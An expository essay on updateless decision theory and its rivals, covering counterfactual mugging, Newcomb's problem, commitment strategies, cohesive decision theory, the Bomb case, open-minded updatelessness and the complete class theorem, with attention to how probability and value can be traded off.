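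In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability *p* that the learner will take one box, but not which action it will take this time. Taking one box pays 10 with probability *p* and otherwise nothing. Taking both pays 15 with probability *p* and otherwise 5. Whatever *p* is, taking both pays 5 more on average, and the learner's estimates come to show this. But the policy as a whole pays 5 + 5*p* on average, which increases with *p*. The learner drifts towards taking both boxes and earns 5, although always taking one would earn 10.

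Bell and colleagues prove that a policy is ratifiable in every state such a learner keeps visiting if the learner settles on that policy, its estimates become accurate, and it eventually stops taking inferior actions. Otherwise the estimates would eventually show that another action was better, and the learner would abandon the policy. Their test for ratifiability compares actions only at the learner's real choices. CDT reasons the same way when the agent assigns zero probability to being the predictor's copy. This is why the learner takes both boxes and an agent using CDT with SIA may not.

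The result depends on what the predictor knows. If it predicts the action itself with some fixed accuracy, and the learner can't randomise unpredictably, taking one box earns more on average. Bell and colleagues note that an ordinary decision process can represent this version of the problem. A learner that tries both actions would then learn to take one box, as a follower of EDT does.

A learner that stops exploring only has to meet a weaker condition, that all the actions it still takes have equal value. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, so the learner could go on taking one box because it no longer tries the alternative. Even a learner that explores enough can settle on an inferior policy in a coordination game. In Bell and colleagues' example, the learner gets a reward of 2 if it and an opponent with the same policy both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*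 and nothing otherwise. Like the $10 or $20 problem, this game has three ratifiable policies, and the best is to always choose *a*.

Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, Death has gone to whichever of two cities he predicts the agent will be in. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability 1/2, which is also the best policy. A common type of learner takes the action it rates highest nearly all the time and otherwise picks at random, so it can't converge to an even mixture. Bell and colleagues also construct a three-action problem in which learners that adjust their probabilities more smoothly move away from the only ratifiable policy.

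Aryal and colleagues addressed the problem in 2026 with a learner that uses the infra-Bayesian update. This update never adds corners to the set of evaluations, so the learner needs to store only the corners. They report that it chose the best strategy in Newcomb's problem and, in an environment with unknown probabilities, had lower worst-case regret (the reward lost by not following the best policy) than conventional learners. It handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. It also starts with a model of the type of environment it is in, whereas Bell and colleagues' learners learn only from their rewards.

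## Reaching the same policy by committing in advance

An agent that suspects it is Omega's simulation has a reason to pay when Omega asks, but an agent could also commit to paying beforehand. Before the coin toss, a follower of EDT would want to make that commitment, and so would a follower of CDT if Omega had not yet made its prediction. Neither can prepare for such problems one by one, because they usually come without warning. But an agent can make a general commitment today to act in any future problem as it would have wanted to commit itself to act if it had known about that problem today.

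### Son of X

In *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, Stastny calls this a meta-commitment. An agent that follows decision theory X and makes this commitment becomes *Son of X*. Committing is itself an action, and a good one by X's own standards, so the argument doesn't require anyone to give up CDT or EDT first.

The commitment can be useful even when nobody rewards the agent for its policy. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, discusses a betting problem that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius devised. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet. A follower of EDT bets on the Red Sox after either announcement, because a winning bet on them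 pays more and a losing bet on them costs less. This agent can expect to lose $7 over the series. A follower of CDT ignores the announcements, bets on the Yankees and can expect to gain $7. A follower of Son of EDT also bets on the Yankees, because it judges its policy by what it believed before any announcement.

An agent that can't bind itself might foresee that it will refuse to pay Omega, and plan on refusing. Philosophers call such an agent a *sophisticated* chooser. Sylvester Kollin, commenting on Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), points out that it is dynamically consistent, because it never planned to pay. Wei Dai replied that, before the toss, it would still make itself an agent that pays if it could. Sticking to one's plans is therefore an easier test for a decision theory to pass than *self-recommendation*, which requires the theory to be among the best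 theories to adopt by its own standards.

### Where Son of X refuses and UDT pays

Suppose Omega makes its prediction on Monday, the agent makes its general commitment on Tuesday, and Omega tosses the coin on Wednesday. Son of CDT refuses to pay, because its commitment came too late to influence the prediction. If Omega had predicted from the agent's DNA at birth, any commitment would have come too late.

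Son of EDT can still pay, because committing on Tuesday may be evidence of what Omega predicted on Monday. EDT recommends committing to pay if doing so raises the probability of a favourable prediction by more than 0.01. But if the agent already knows everything about itself that Omega relied on, committing gives no further evidence of the prediction, and Son of EDT refuses as well.

If Omega's request comes before any commitment, neither Son of CDT nor Son of EDT has a reason to pay. The agent could still adopt the general commitment at that point, but it would already know the result of the toss. Meacham describes an agent that knows from the very start what both of Newcomb's boxes contain. If it follows EDT, it takes both boxes even if it can bind itself. It never expected to get rich by taking only one box, so in Meacham's view nobody can fairly ask it why it isn't rich.

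| When the agent commits | Son of CDT | Son of EDT | UDT (needs no commitment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Omega predicts | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| After the prediction but before learning the result | Refuses | Can pay | Pays |
| After hearing "tails" | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

Partial knowledge can also change which policy an agent commits to. If the agent is already 99.5% sure of tails when it commits, the policy of paying has an expected value of 0.005 × $10,000 − 0.995 × $100 = −$49.50, so the agent commits to refusing.

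The same reasoning applies to mathematical facts. Suppose Omega uses the parity of the trillionth digit of π instead of a coin. An agent that thought odd and even equally likely when it committed will pay, even if it has since calculated the digit and knows that it has lost. An agent that already knew the digit when it committed will refuse. To pay anyway, it would need *logical updatelessness*, which means choosing by a prior that treats known mathematical facts as uncertain. Dai's formulas don't determine whether a UDT agent does this, because they don't specify its prior.

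Stastny doubts that there is a compelling reason to be updateless about logical facts one has known from the start. A world in which the digit has the other parity is impossible, so an agent needs a reason to give it weight. An agent that committed before it knew the parity has a reason, because it once considered that world possible and made a deal on that basis.

### Resolute choice and rational dispositions

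Philosophers were arguing about such commitments before UDT existed, mostly using examples of promises, threats and temptation. They disagree about whether an agent that carries out its plan has come to prefer doing so by the time it acts, or is acting against its preferences.

Edward McClennen's *resolute* chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and sticks to it. According to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, McClennen thinks of the earlier self as controlling and the later self as not completely independent of it. The earlier self's deliberation produces a rule that guides later choices and shapes the agent's preferences to suit. When the later self's preferences still contradict the earlier self's, McClennen holds that the later self has an incentive to comply where being resolute is the best outcome for both. *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, a chapter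 of the same book, adds that a plan must be defensible both when the agent makes it and when the agent carries it out. The defence is that coordinating over time saves scarce resources that the agent values at both times.

This reasoning suits the worker who keeps putting off saving for retirement, because both the planning self and the self on payday would rather not waste money on schemes to control each other. It gives much less support to paying Omega. Once the coin lands tails, the agent who pays loses $100 and gets no benefit, so the plan is defensible only from the point of view before the toss. Kollin finds McClennen's 1990 book unclear on what resoluteness is. At times it seems to be an ability to make internal commitments, and at other times a particular sensitivity to the sequence of choices the agent is in.

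David Gauthier argued that it can be rational to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme instead of maximising one's own utility, as McClennen (2009) summarises in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, first published in 1988. On this view, the agent's preferences stay the same but it acts against them, because having the disposition is worth more than any single chance to cheat.

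By 1994 Gauthier held that it is never rational to act on an intention if you expect this to leave your life worse than if you had never formed it (MacIntosh 2022). In the problem called Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver who is good at predicting people finds you dying in the desert without money, and will take you to the city only if he predicts that you will pay him $1,000 when you arrive. Paying leaves you poorer but alive, which is better than never having intended to pay. But after Omega's coin lands tails, paying leaves you $100 worse off than if you had never intended to pay. Gauthier's test therefore favours paying the driver and refusing Omega, whereas a UDT agent pays both.

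Parfit (2001) thought that even this kind of loyalty went too far, and objected to Gauthier's claim that we should adhere to a disposition if its past benefits were greater than its future harms. Parfit grants that the claim has some appeal for promises, since someone who has gained from being trustworthy may think it rational to remain so when it becomes a burden. But in his example, someone on an island has a disposition to ignore threats, which once saved their life. They will now die unless they hand over a coconut, and a rescue party that would soon free them has just landed on the beach. Parfit sees no reason to die for a disposition that was once useful. The objection applies with more force to paying Omega after tails, because that payer may never have received any benefit.

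One can also conclude that a rational agent should change what it wants. If intending to do something requires preferring to do it, and the intention is valuable enough, the agent has a reason to acquire the preference. Someone who came to want to pay Omega for its own sake would pay while maximising utility in the ordinary way. An artificial agent could create a Son of X that pays Omega $100 either by rewriting its utility function so that it likes paying, or by keeping its utility function and rewriting the procedure that selects its actions.

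### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham removed the need for any act of commitment. His starting point was a 2004 defence of standard decision theory by Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who argued that if a theory leads agents to disaster only when they can't bind themselves, this doesn't count against the theory. In their example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time, ever faster, so that he finishes within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, and the whole apple is worth 1. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden, a loss of 10. One more piece never makes the difference between a finite number and an infinite one, so she takes each piece and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself, she would stop after some large finite number.

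Meacham's reply is that this only says Eve would be fine in some other situation. She can't bind herself in this one, and other decision rules would have saved her. One of them is *cohesive decision theory*, which tells an agent to do what it would have bound itself to do, whether or not it ever could have. A *comprehensive strategy* (CS) assigns an action to every decision problem, where a decision problem consists of the agent's beliefs, its utilities and the available actions. The agent follows the strategy with the highest value of

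CoEU(CS) = Σ *ic*(*w* : CS) × *iu*(*w*),

where the sum runs over possible worlds *w*. Here *iu*(*w*) is the agent's initial utility for *w*, and *ic*(*w* : CS) is its initial credence in *w* on the supposition that it follows the strategy. There is an evidential version and a causal one, depending on how the agent makes that supposition.

This is close to UDT1.1, though it doesn't mention programs or copies of the agent. It requires no willpower, foresight or earlier promise, so it can recommend paying Omega even if the agent has just heard of the game. What it recommends can depend on what "initial" means. Meacham finds it arbitrary to use the first beliefs an agent happened to have, and prefers the credences it ought to have if it had no evidence. An agent whose first beliefs included the contents of both boxes would take both on the first reading, but on Meacham's reading an evidential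 version of the theory can recommend taking one.

If a cohesive agent's desires have changed, the formula above makes it serve the old ones, so it can act against its current preferences. Meacham also gives a version that uses the agent's current utilities and its best estimate of its initial credences. An agent using this version wants the same outcomes as an ordinary agent with the same utilities. After tails it would still rather have $100 than not, but it doesn't choose actions by their effects in the one world it now believes is actual.

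Several people asked Meacham why anyone should choose what seemed reasonable by their initial credences instead of their current ones. Meacham replies that if "reasonable" just means maximising expected utility by current credences, the question already assumes that current credences are the right ones to use. That seems correct, but it doesn't favour either side. Meacham also argues that the theory gives intuitively better advice, but admits that it sometimes doesn't. For example, on this theory an alcoholic should go to the bar, because "go and don't drink" is a better strategy than staying at home, even if the alcoholic expects to drink.

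### The bomb in the left-hand box

The philosopher Will MacAskill designed a case called Bomb in which this sort of advice looks much worse. In one version, the agent is the last person in the universe and must take one of two transparent boxes set out by Omega, who is long dead. The right-hand box contains a glitter bomb that will take hours to clean up. Omega put a real bomb in the left-hand box if it predicted that the agent, on seeing a bomb there, would take the right-hand box. Otherwise it left the left-hand box empty. Omega's error rate is one in a trillion trillion. The agent sees a bomb in the left-hand box.

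An agent whose policy is to take the left-hand box even when it sees a bomb there will almost always find the box empty and have nothing to clean, but has a 10⁻²⁴ probability of burning to death. An agent whose policy is to take the right-hand box on seeing a bomb will almost certainly spend hours cleaning. Judged in advance, the first policy is better unless burning to death is more than about 10²⁴ times as bad as the cleaning. Below that threshold, under UDT, the agent should take the box with the bomb in it. The same is true under functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT in which the agent judges an action as the output of a function that other parts of the world may also compute. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed a paper on FDT, called this recommendation "insane".

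One way to defend these theories is to concede that the choice isn't rational in the usual sense and call the project *commitment theory*. It is the study of how we should force our future selves to be irrational, whereas decision theory is the study of which choices are rational. An agent makes one "great commitment", as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. From then on it acts as FDT recommends, out of loyalty to its past self, and doesn't claim to be changing the past or helping people in other possible worlds. In Bomb, it takes the left-hand box while desperately wanting to take the other, which makes this the clearest example, among the views considered here, of an agent acting against its preferences.

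The phrase "good to have committed to" is ambiguous, so the proponent of this recasting is too quick to say that the great commitment is good by definition. If the phrase means good by the agent's beliefs on the day it commits, the agent is Son of X and treats everything it knew that day as settled. If it means good by some earlier or idealised prior, the recommendations match UDT's, but an agent that has just heard "tails" can no longer justify the commitment by its present standards. The proponent thinks this gap hardly matters for people, since nobody has predicted them closely enough to distinguish someone who will make the commitment later from someone who follows FDT. That may well be true, but it depends on the predictors people have met and doesn't make the theories equivalent.

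The proponent has different doubts about the recasting and would rather keep the older way of thinking. On this view, the recasting ultimately fails because anyone who tries to justify taking the left-hand box as the correct decision will sooner or later have to discuss metaphysical questions about alternate realities or the nature of computations. Whether a person could keep the commitment if it meant dying is also an open psychological question.

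In real life, someone who saw the bomb should wonder whether they had misunderstood the situation. An updateless agent can plan for that possibility. Suppose its prior gives a probability of one in a billion to the story being false, and that in that case the left-hand box contains a bomb half the time whatever the agent would do. Taking the left-hand box regardless then carries a risk of death of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. It is the better policy only if death is less than about two billion times as bad as the cleaning, a far lower threshold than 10²⁴. Much of the case's force depends on the assumption that the agent is surer of Omega's reliability than anyone could be.

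### Choosing a policy early in one's reasoning

Son of X fixes its standpoint on a particular date. An agent with limited computing power has a similar choice within a single decision, because each calculation it finishes can settle something that a useful policy would have left open. Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposes that such an agent choose its policy near the beginning of its thinking. The proposal uses a *logical inductor*, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. If the agent has time to reach stage *n*:

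1. It runs the inductor to a much earlier stage *f*(*n*), such as log *n*.
2. Using those early beliefs, it selects the policy with the highest expected utility. Each policy is a program that takes the agent's later beliefs and returns an action.
3. It runs the inductor on to stage *n* and gives the results to the policy.

The early beliefs act as the prior and the later beliefs as the observation. If Omega bets on a digit of π, this agent pays as long as the digit is too hard to compute by stage *f*(*n*). If *f* grows more slowly, the agent also pays when the digit is easier to compute, but it takes longer to arrive at sensible policies. To pay when Omega bets on the third digit of π, an agent has to choose its policy while it knows almost no arithmetic, so its other choices will be worse.

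Committing in advance also works when the agent can compute more than its predictor. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent could simulate the predictor, work out what is in the opaque box, and take both boxes. The predictor would expect this and leave the opaque box empty. If the agent instead chooses its policy early enough for the predictor to follow the choice, it chooses to take one box and gets the money.

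In a stranger example, a creator read an agent's code and ran the agent only if it would predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. It plants them if it selects its policy before it has worked out that it exists. If it starts out knowing that it exists, it is like someone who hears "tails" before having had a chance to commit.

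Demski says this is not quite a restatement of Son of X. The early stage could in principle hand control to any program, but in the interesting cases it selects a simple policy that leaves most of the thinking to be done with the later beliefs. Demski also calls the method a dirty trick, because the designer has no guidance on which *f* to use.

At least one problem appears unsolvable by any choice of *f*. An agent gets 5 for staying where it is, 10 for crossing a bridge, and 0 if a troll blows up the bridge. The troll does this exactly when the agent is crossing as a random experiment. Demski sketches a proof that the agent will eventually conclude that crossing always leads to 0, and will then stop crossing except as an experiment. Demski had not checked the proof in detail, and Paul Christiano, another researcher, doubted it in the comments.

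### Which information to set aside

An agent can be updateless about some facts and not others. If it may learn three facts, it could commit to setting aside any of 2³ = 8 sets of them, from none to all three. Soto points out that such *partially updateless* agents can't all be ranked from least to most updateless. For example, an agent that sets aside the coin but not the digit is neither more nor less updateless than one that does the reverse.

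Soto argues that each choice on this list trades the benefits of learning against the benefits of coordination. An agent that lets its actions depend on the digit of π can no longer coordinate with the version of itself that would have found the opposite parity. If it ignores the digit so that it can coordinate, it can't use the digit for anything else. An agent that knew exactly where the digit would be useful could have both benefits. For example, if only a quiz host would ever ask about the digit, the agent could commit to calculating it for the quiz and forgetting it afterwards. But agents rarely know in advance where a fact will be useful or harmful. They also can't learn everything first and then decide what to ignore, because that decision would depend on everything they had learned.

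Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents don't refuse to learn. For such an agent, learning means reacting to new information as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and restated the problem as whether to let an action depend on a piece of information, which a fully updateless agent has to decide using its prior. This restatement is fairer to UDT, since an updateless agent can still check the sky before deciding whether to take an umbrella. A fully updateless agent does, however, give up the chance to replace a bad prior with a better one.

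A commenter suggested that an agent should update on everything it calculates but not on what it observes. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. It would pay when the prize depends on a coin toss but refuse when it depends on a digit of π, and the commenter was content to lose the prize in the second case. Soto doubts that the line between calculation and observation is sharp, and fears that other agents would gain an advantage by ignoring it.

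### When the prior left something out

The prior can seem a poor guide even in counterfactual mugging. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), also by Demski, describes a case in which Omega returns a week after the agent has paid and makes the same request about the same toss. The prior still gives heads and tails equal chances, so the calculation still favours paying. If Omega comes every week for a year, the agent will have paid $5,200 over a toss that it knew from the start had landed tails.

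Agents can also fail to conceive of a possibility, which is different from thinking it unlikely. Macé, Clifton and Kollin illustrate this in *Open-minded updatelessness* with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. Alice's opponent predicts her policy perfectly and moves first. She gets 0 if she dares and the opponent swerves, −1 if she swerves and the opponent dares, and −10 if both dare. A normal opponent swerves if it predicts that she would dare no matter what it does, so always daring looks best to her.

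Then the opponent dares, and it occurs to Alice that some opponents may be crazy and dare whatever she does. Ordinary updating can't handle this, because her prior contained no such hypothesis. A *closed-minded* agent ignores the new idea and keeps daring. An *open-minded* agent asks what prior it should have had at the outset, given everything it can now conceive of, and switches to the policy that is best by that prior. If *p* is the prior probability Alice should have given to a crazy opponent, always daring is worth −10*p* and swerving when the opponent dares is worth −1, so an open-minded Alice swerves if *p* is above 0.1.

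A normal opponent can take advantage of this. It predicts that daring will make Alice think of crazy opponents and swerve, so it dares, and she gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues also define a version of open-mindedness that keeps to the old policy whenever switching would expose the agent to such tricks. With this version, Alice keeps daring and crashes if the opponent really is crazy. They prove that no agent can both always avoid exploitation and always follow the policy that is best by its revised prior, and they prefer an agent that follows that policy.

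A LessWrong reader commented on *Open-minded updatelessness* that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. Macé and colleagues replied that the open-minded agent gives up no expected value, because it does what would have been optimal under the prior it now thinks it should have started with. This is true under the revised prior but not under Alice's original prior, and an opponent who can choose what she becomes aware of has some control over which prior she uses.

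A comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* explains that the original idea allowed an agent to revise its prior after philosophical reflection on how to set priors, as well as in response to new possibilities. The agent might adopt an objective prior, for example, if it concluded that there was one. An agent that is open-minded in this way can't predict exactly which policy it will follow after more thought.

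## One choice explained by different priors, values and motives

It is easy to see why someone who doesn't yet know how the coin will land would build an agent that pays Omega. McAllister pointed out in 2010 that it is much harder to say what the agent itself could be thinking when it hands over $100 and knows that it will get nothing back. McAllister left the UDT formalism exactly as it was and described three possible answers:

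- All possible worlds are equally real to the agent. It sees itself as acting in all of them at once, and sometimes makes one worse to make another better. McAllister thought this was roughly Dai's own view.
- Only one world is actual, but the agent also cares about the merely possible ones and never stops caring. After paying, it is glad that Omega gave it $10,000 in a world that didn't come about.
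- Only one world is actual, and the agent cares about nothing else. It pays because paying is right, and "right" means scoring highest on a fixed function that its builder installed.

McAllister wanted to develop the last account, and compared the agent to a deontologist, someone who judges acts by rules and not by their consequences. On this account, the builder put 0.5 in the agent's calculation because the builder thought heads was 50% likely, but the number is no longer a belief. The agent has heard "tails" and now believes heads is impossible. This makes it easier to think of the agent as learning things than if it went on caring about worlds it knows will never happen.

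Dai asked how this helped anyone understand UDT, since it seems possible to describe any agent this way. A CDT agent that keeps the $100 also does what scores highest on its built-in function. Nesov complained that McAllister had put the whole agent in an opaque box and labelled the box as approved. One could equally say that the right thing for a program that adds one to a number is to return the number plus one, but nobody would understand the program any better. McAllister replied that the account was an interpretation, like treating a machine as if it had beliefs and desires, and was never meant as a discovery about the agent or as advice on how to design one. This defence seems fair, but it means even someone who read the agent's source code could not tell which of the three accounts was true, because they all describe the same program.

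Nesov's criticism also led McAllister to restrict the proposal to agents whose utility for a combination of histories adds up across worlds:

*U*(*E*₁, *E*₂, …) = Σ pr(*P*ᵢ) × *u*ᵢ(*E*ᵢ),

where pr(*P*ᵢ) is the probability of world *P*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ is the utility of what happens there. Dai's formalism also allows agents that don't fit this pattern. Suppose an agent cares only about whichever of the two worlds goes worse. If it pays Omega, the worse world is the one where it loses $100. If it refuses, it gets nothing in either. It therefore refuses, and its calculation contains no probability of heads for anyone to interpret.

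### Probabilities as degrees of caring

Dai had already considered four readings of these numbers in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* They could be beliefs about which world is real, or beliefs about which of many real worlds one is in. They could also measure how real each world is. Or they could measure how much one cares about each world, with every possible world being real. Dai found something arbitrary in all four readings but leaned towards the last, because people are allowed to have arbitrary values.

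Garrabrant takes the same view in *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs*. When he says a coin has a 90% chance of landing heads, he means that he cares nine times as much about the futures where it lands heads as about those where it lands tails. The philosopher Hilary Greaves reaches a similar position from physics in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*. She argues that if every possible result of a quantum measurement occurs, each in its own branch of the universe, there is nothing to be uncertain about beforehand. A rational agent can still care about its future branches to different degrees, and she interprets the probabilities as those degrees. The branches her agent cares about are all in its future, whereas an agent who pays Omega would have to care about a branch it has already missed.

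A reader of Dai's post asked why, on this view, people shouldn't care only about the worlds where everything goes well. Dai answered that people don't have such a prior. If someone proved to you that all possible worlds were real, you probably wouldn't spend your savings on lottery tickets.

### Exchanging probability for value

Whichever reading is right, an agent's choices don't show how much of its motivation comes from probability and how much from value. Suppose Ada thinks Omega's coin is fair and values a dollar the same after heads as after tails. Ben thinks the coin had a 90% chance of landing heads, and he values a dollar nine times as much after tails as after heads.

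| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of heads | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Utility of gaining $10,000 after heads | 10,000 | 5,555.56 |
| Probability of tails | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Utility of losing $100 after tails | −100 | −500 |
| Value of planning to pay | 4,950 | 4,950 |

Ada and Ben make the same choices in every bet on this coin, not just in Omega's. If we replace each probability *p*ᵢ with any other positive probability *q*ᵢ, and each utility *u*ᵢ with *p*ᵢ*u*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ, their product stays the same, and so does the expected utility of every policy. Ada and Ben would also make the same choice if they used their updated probabilities, since both would refuse to pay.

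The Sleeping Beauty problem gives another example. The commenter cousin_it, replying to Demski's *Complete Class* (2018), prefers a version of UDT with no probabilities, only utilities for combinations of outcomes. He observes that Beauty can then seem to assign the coin different probabilities depending on what she wants. Suppose that each time she wakes, she can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. If she cares about her total winnings, she buys two tickets after tails and one after heads, so she will pay up to 67 cents for each, as if heads had a probability of 1/3. If she cares about her average winnings per waking, she will pay only up to 50 cents, as if heads had a probability of 1/2. She doesn't need any belief about which waking this is in either case.

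### Why refusing can also be UDT-like

Stastny's test for a UDT-like policy, that *some* updateless agent would choose the same way, is very easy to pass. An updateless agent that gives heads a prior probability *p* pays Omega only if

10,000*p* > 100(1 − *p*),

or *p* > 1/101. An updateless agent with a prior of 1/200 therefore refuses, and anyone who refuses has a UDT-like policy too.

The same is true of taking both boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which is the best policy for anyone whose prior gives the predictor less than about a 50% chance of being right. A follower of CDT who refuses Omega and takes both boxes would pass the test in both problems. So would someone who takes an umbrella only when the sky is clear, because that is the best policy for a person who thinks the chance of rain is 70% under a clear sky and 10% under a grey one.

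A few policies cannot be explained by a choice of prior alone. In the $10 or $20 problem, each policy earns the same amount however the coin lands, so an agent that prefers more money to less and compares whole policies will choose $20 both times, whatever it believes about the coin. A UDT1 agent can get stuck on $10, which such an agent would never do.

### The complete class theorem

One policy *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. The *complete class theorem*, which goes back to Wald, covers problems with finitely many states, observations and actions in which agents may randomise. The theorem shows that every undominated policy in such a problem has the highest expected utility under some prior.

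Demski uses an example with two possible worlds to show why randomising matters. A safe action is worth 2 in both worlds. One risky action is worth 1 in the first world and 10 in the second, and another is worth 10 in the first and 1 in the second. Neither risky action dominates the safe one, but no prior makes the safe one the best choice, because under any prior the better risky action has an expected value of at least 5.5. If the agent can toss a coin to choose between the risky actions, its expected value is 5.5 in both worlds. This mixture dominates the safe action, so the theorem no longer requires a prior that makes the safe action best.

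The proof is geometric. Plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its expected payoffs in the different worlds. Because the agent can mix any two policies, the points form a convex region, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If a policy is undominated, no point in this region improves on it. A flat surface (a straight line, if there are only two worlds) therefore separates the region from the points that would be improvements. The direction at right angles to this surface gives each world a weight of zero or more. Dividing the weights by their total turns them into a prior, and no available policy has a higher average payoff under that prior than the undominated one.

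In counterfactual mugging, suppose that an agent pays with probability *r* and that Omega awards the prize with the same probability. The agent's expected payoff is 10,000*r* after heads and −100*r* after tails. If the prior probability of heads is exactly 1/101, the overall expected payoff is zero for every *r*. Every possible policy in this problem is therefore optimal under some prior, which makes it UDT-like. An agent that pays 37% of the time, for example, is optimal under this prior, though only because all the options tie.

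The proof assumes that the payoff from mixing two policies is the average of their separate payoffs, and a predictor that punished randomising could break this assumption. In Demski's example, the agent might then have only the three original actions to choose from, and the safe action would be undominated but not optimal under any prior.

Demski originally made a stronger claim, that one can always find a prior that gives every world a positive probability. The commenter jessicata found a counterexample. Suppose a forecaster predicts a coin flip and loses points according to the square of their error. Giving heads a probability of zero is undominated, because no other forecast does as well when the coin lands tails. But only someone certain of tails would make that forecast. Demski conceded the point but suspected that the stronger claim might still hold if the agent has finitely many actions,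 unlike a forecaster who can name any probability.

Allowing priors that assign zero probability to some outcomes makes the test even easier to pass. Suppose an agent's policy on hearing "tails" is to pay Omega and then burn another $1,000. This policy is worse than just paying, but an agent whose prior gave heads a probability of 1 would be indifferent between the two.

The most important objection here, also from jessicata, is that the theorem shows that a prior can *rationalise* an undominated policy, not that the agent used a prior to generate it. For example, a very cautious agent might choose whatever has the best expected payoff in its worst world. In Demski's example, this agent mixes the two risky actions equally. The same mix is optimal for someone who thinks both worlds are equally likely, but that person would be equally happy with either risky action alone. The even prior fits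 the cautious agent's choice but played no part in producing it. Demski basically agreed with the criticism.

### Fixing the prior and the utilities

The test can rule something out only if the prior and the utilities come from somewhere other than the choice being tested. One option is to stipulate them, such as a fair coin and one unit of utility per dollar. Paying Omega is then the only best policy, so someone who refuses fails the test. But this shows only that the refuser doesn't act like an updateless agent with those particular beliefs and values.

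With an artificial agent, one could look up the prior and utilities in its program. This is better evidence, but a designer could replace Ada's numbers with Ben's without changing what the program does. The labels on the numbers record what the designer meant by them.

People have no such labels, and economists have struggled with this for decades. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) contrasts asking an agent what it believes with inferring its beliefs from its bets. Economists usually prefer bets because they want to know which beliefs an agent is ready to act on. But suppose you ask a local expert to bet on an election in a remote country. The expert expects one candidate to win, but thinks that result would be so disastrous that money would be worthless afterwards. The expert will therefore not bet on that candidate, and you will draw the wrong conclusion about who is likely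 to win.

Sometimes an observer can tell from the bets themselves that something besides belief is affecting a person's choices. Baccelli discusses a Mr. Smith, whose wife is about to have an operation that he thinks has a 50% chance of killing her. If she died, he would become more cautious and value money at its square root instead of its face value. He can bet that the operation will fail, or bet for the same prize on an event that has a 10% chance and can only happen if she survives. With a prize of $100 he prefers to bet on the unlikely event, which has an expected value to him of 10 rather than 5. With a prize of $9 he prefers to bet on failure, by 1.5 to 0.9. His beliefs alone can't explain why his preference changes with the size of the prize.

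Ben's bets contain no such clue. He is indifferent between winning any given amount after heads and winning it after tails, so an observer who assumed that dollars were always worth the same to him would conclude that he thinks the coin is fair. Scoring his forecasts wouldn't reveal his real probability either. In Dai's urn problem, an agent does best by stating its real probability, but if Ben valued points as he values dollars, he would do best by giving heads a probability of 0.5.

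One could instead ask Ben whether he would prefer to win a dollar after heads or after tails if the coin were fair. He would prefer tails, while Ada would be indifferent. This preference is hypothetical, since Ben never faces that choice. Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to use preferences that go beyond choices in this way.

We could also let the agent influence the event. Suppose Ada can pay someone to weight the coin so that heads has a probability of 0.6. To turn Ada's original beliefs into Ben's, we multiplied the probability of heads by 1.8 and the probability of tails by 0.2. Doing the same to the weighted coin would give Ben probabilities of 1.08 and 0.08, which is impossible. Ben therefore can't match all of Ada's choices about bets and weighting, provided the weighting doesn't itself change how much they value the money. Anyone who meets Omega after the toss has no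 influence over the coin, but Baccelli argues elsewhere that there may be a solution even for such an agent. Mononen finds in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* that choices often determine both beliefs and utilities when an agent doesn't maximise expected utility. UDT agents do maximise it, so this result doesn't apply to them.

We may be able to test an agent against UDT without separating probability from value, however, because the value of paying Omega depends only on their products, which we can infer from ordinary bets. Before the toss, we could offer the agent a bet that wins $10,000 on heads and loses $100 on tails. Ada and Ben would both accept. An updateless agent with a prior of 1/200 for heads would decline, just as it would refuse to pay Omega. If an agent accepts this bet but refuses to pay a reliable Omega after tails, no single prior and set of utilities can make both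 choices updateless. This assumes that the agent has the same information about the coin in both cases and values Omega's money like any other. An ordinary follower of EDT fails this test. Son of EDT passes if it committed early enough, so passing doesn't show that an agent selects policies as UDT does.

### Caring about what happens in other worlds

McAllister's second account treats caring about other worlds as a way to describe a UDT agent. Stastny considers an agent that really does care about other worlds and updates in the ordinary way. This agent is certain that the coin landed tails, but it still cares about a world where the coin landed heads, perhaps because it thinks that world exists.

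Suppose the agent follows EDT and values a dollar in the heads world as much as *c* dollars in its own. Paying Omega is strong evidence that its counterpart in the heads world gets the $10,000. If we treat this evidence as conclusive, the agent pays when 10,000*c* is greater than 100, which means *c* is greater than 0.01.

An agent that gives the other world weight *c* matches a UDT agent at all stakes only if *c* equals the prior odds of heads against tails, which is 1 for a fair coin. Suppose *c* is only 0.5 and the prize is $150. A UDT agent pays, because the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $150 − 0.5 × $100 = $25. The agent that cares half as much about the other world values the prize at $75, so it keeps its $100. A UDT agent with a prior probability of 1/3 for heads would make the same choices, so this is another case of exchanging probability for value.

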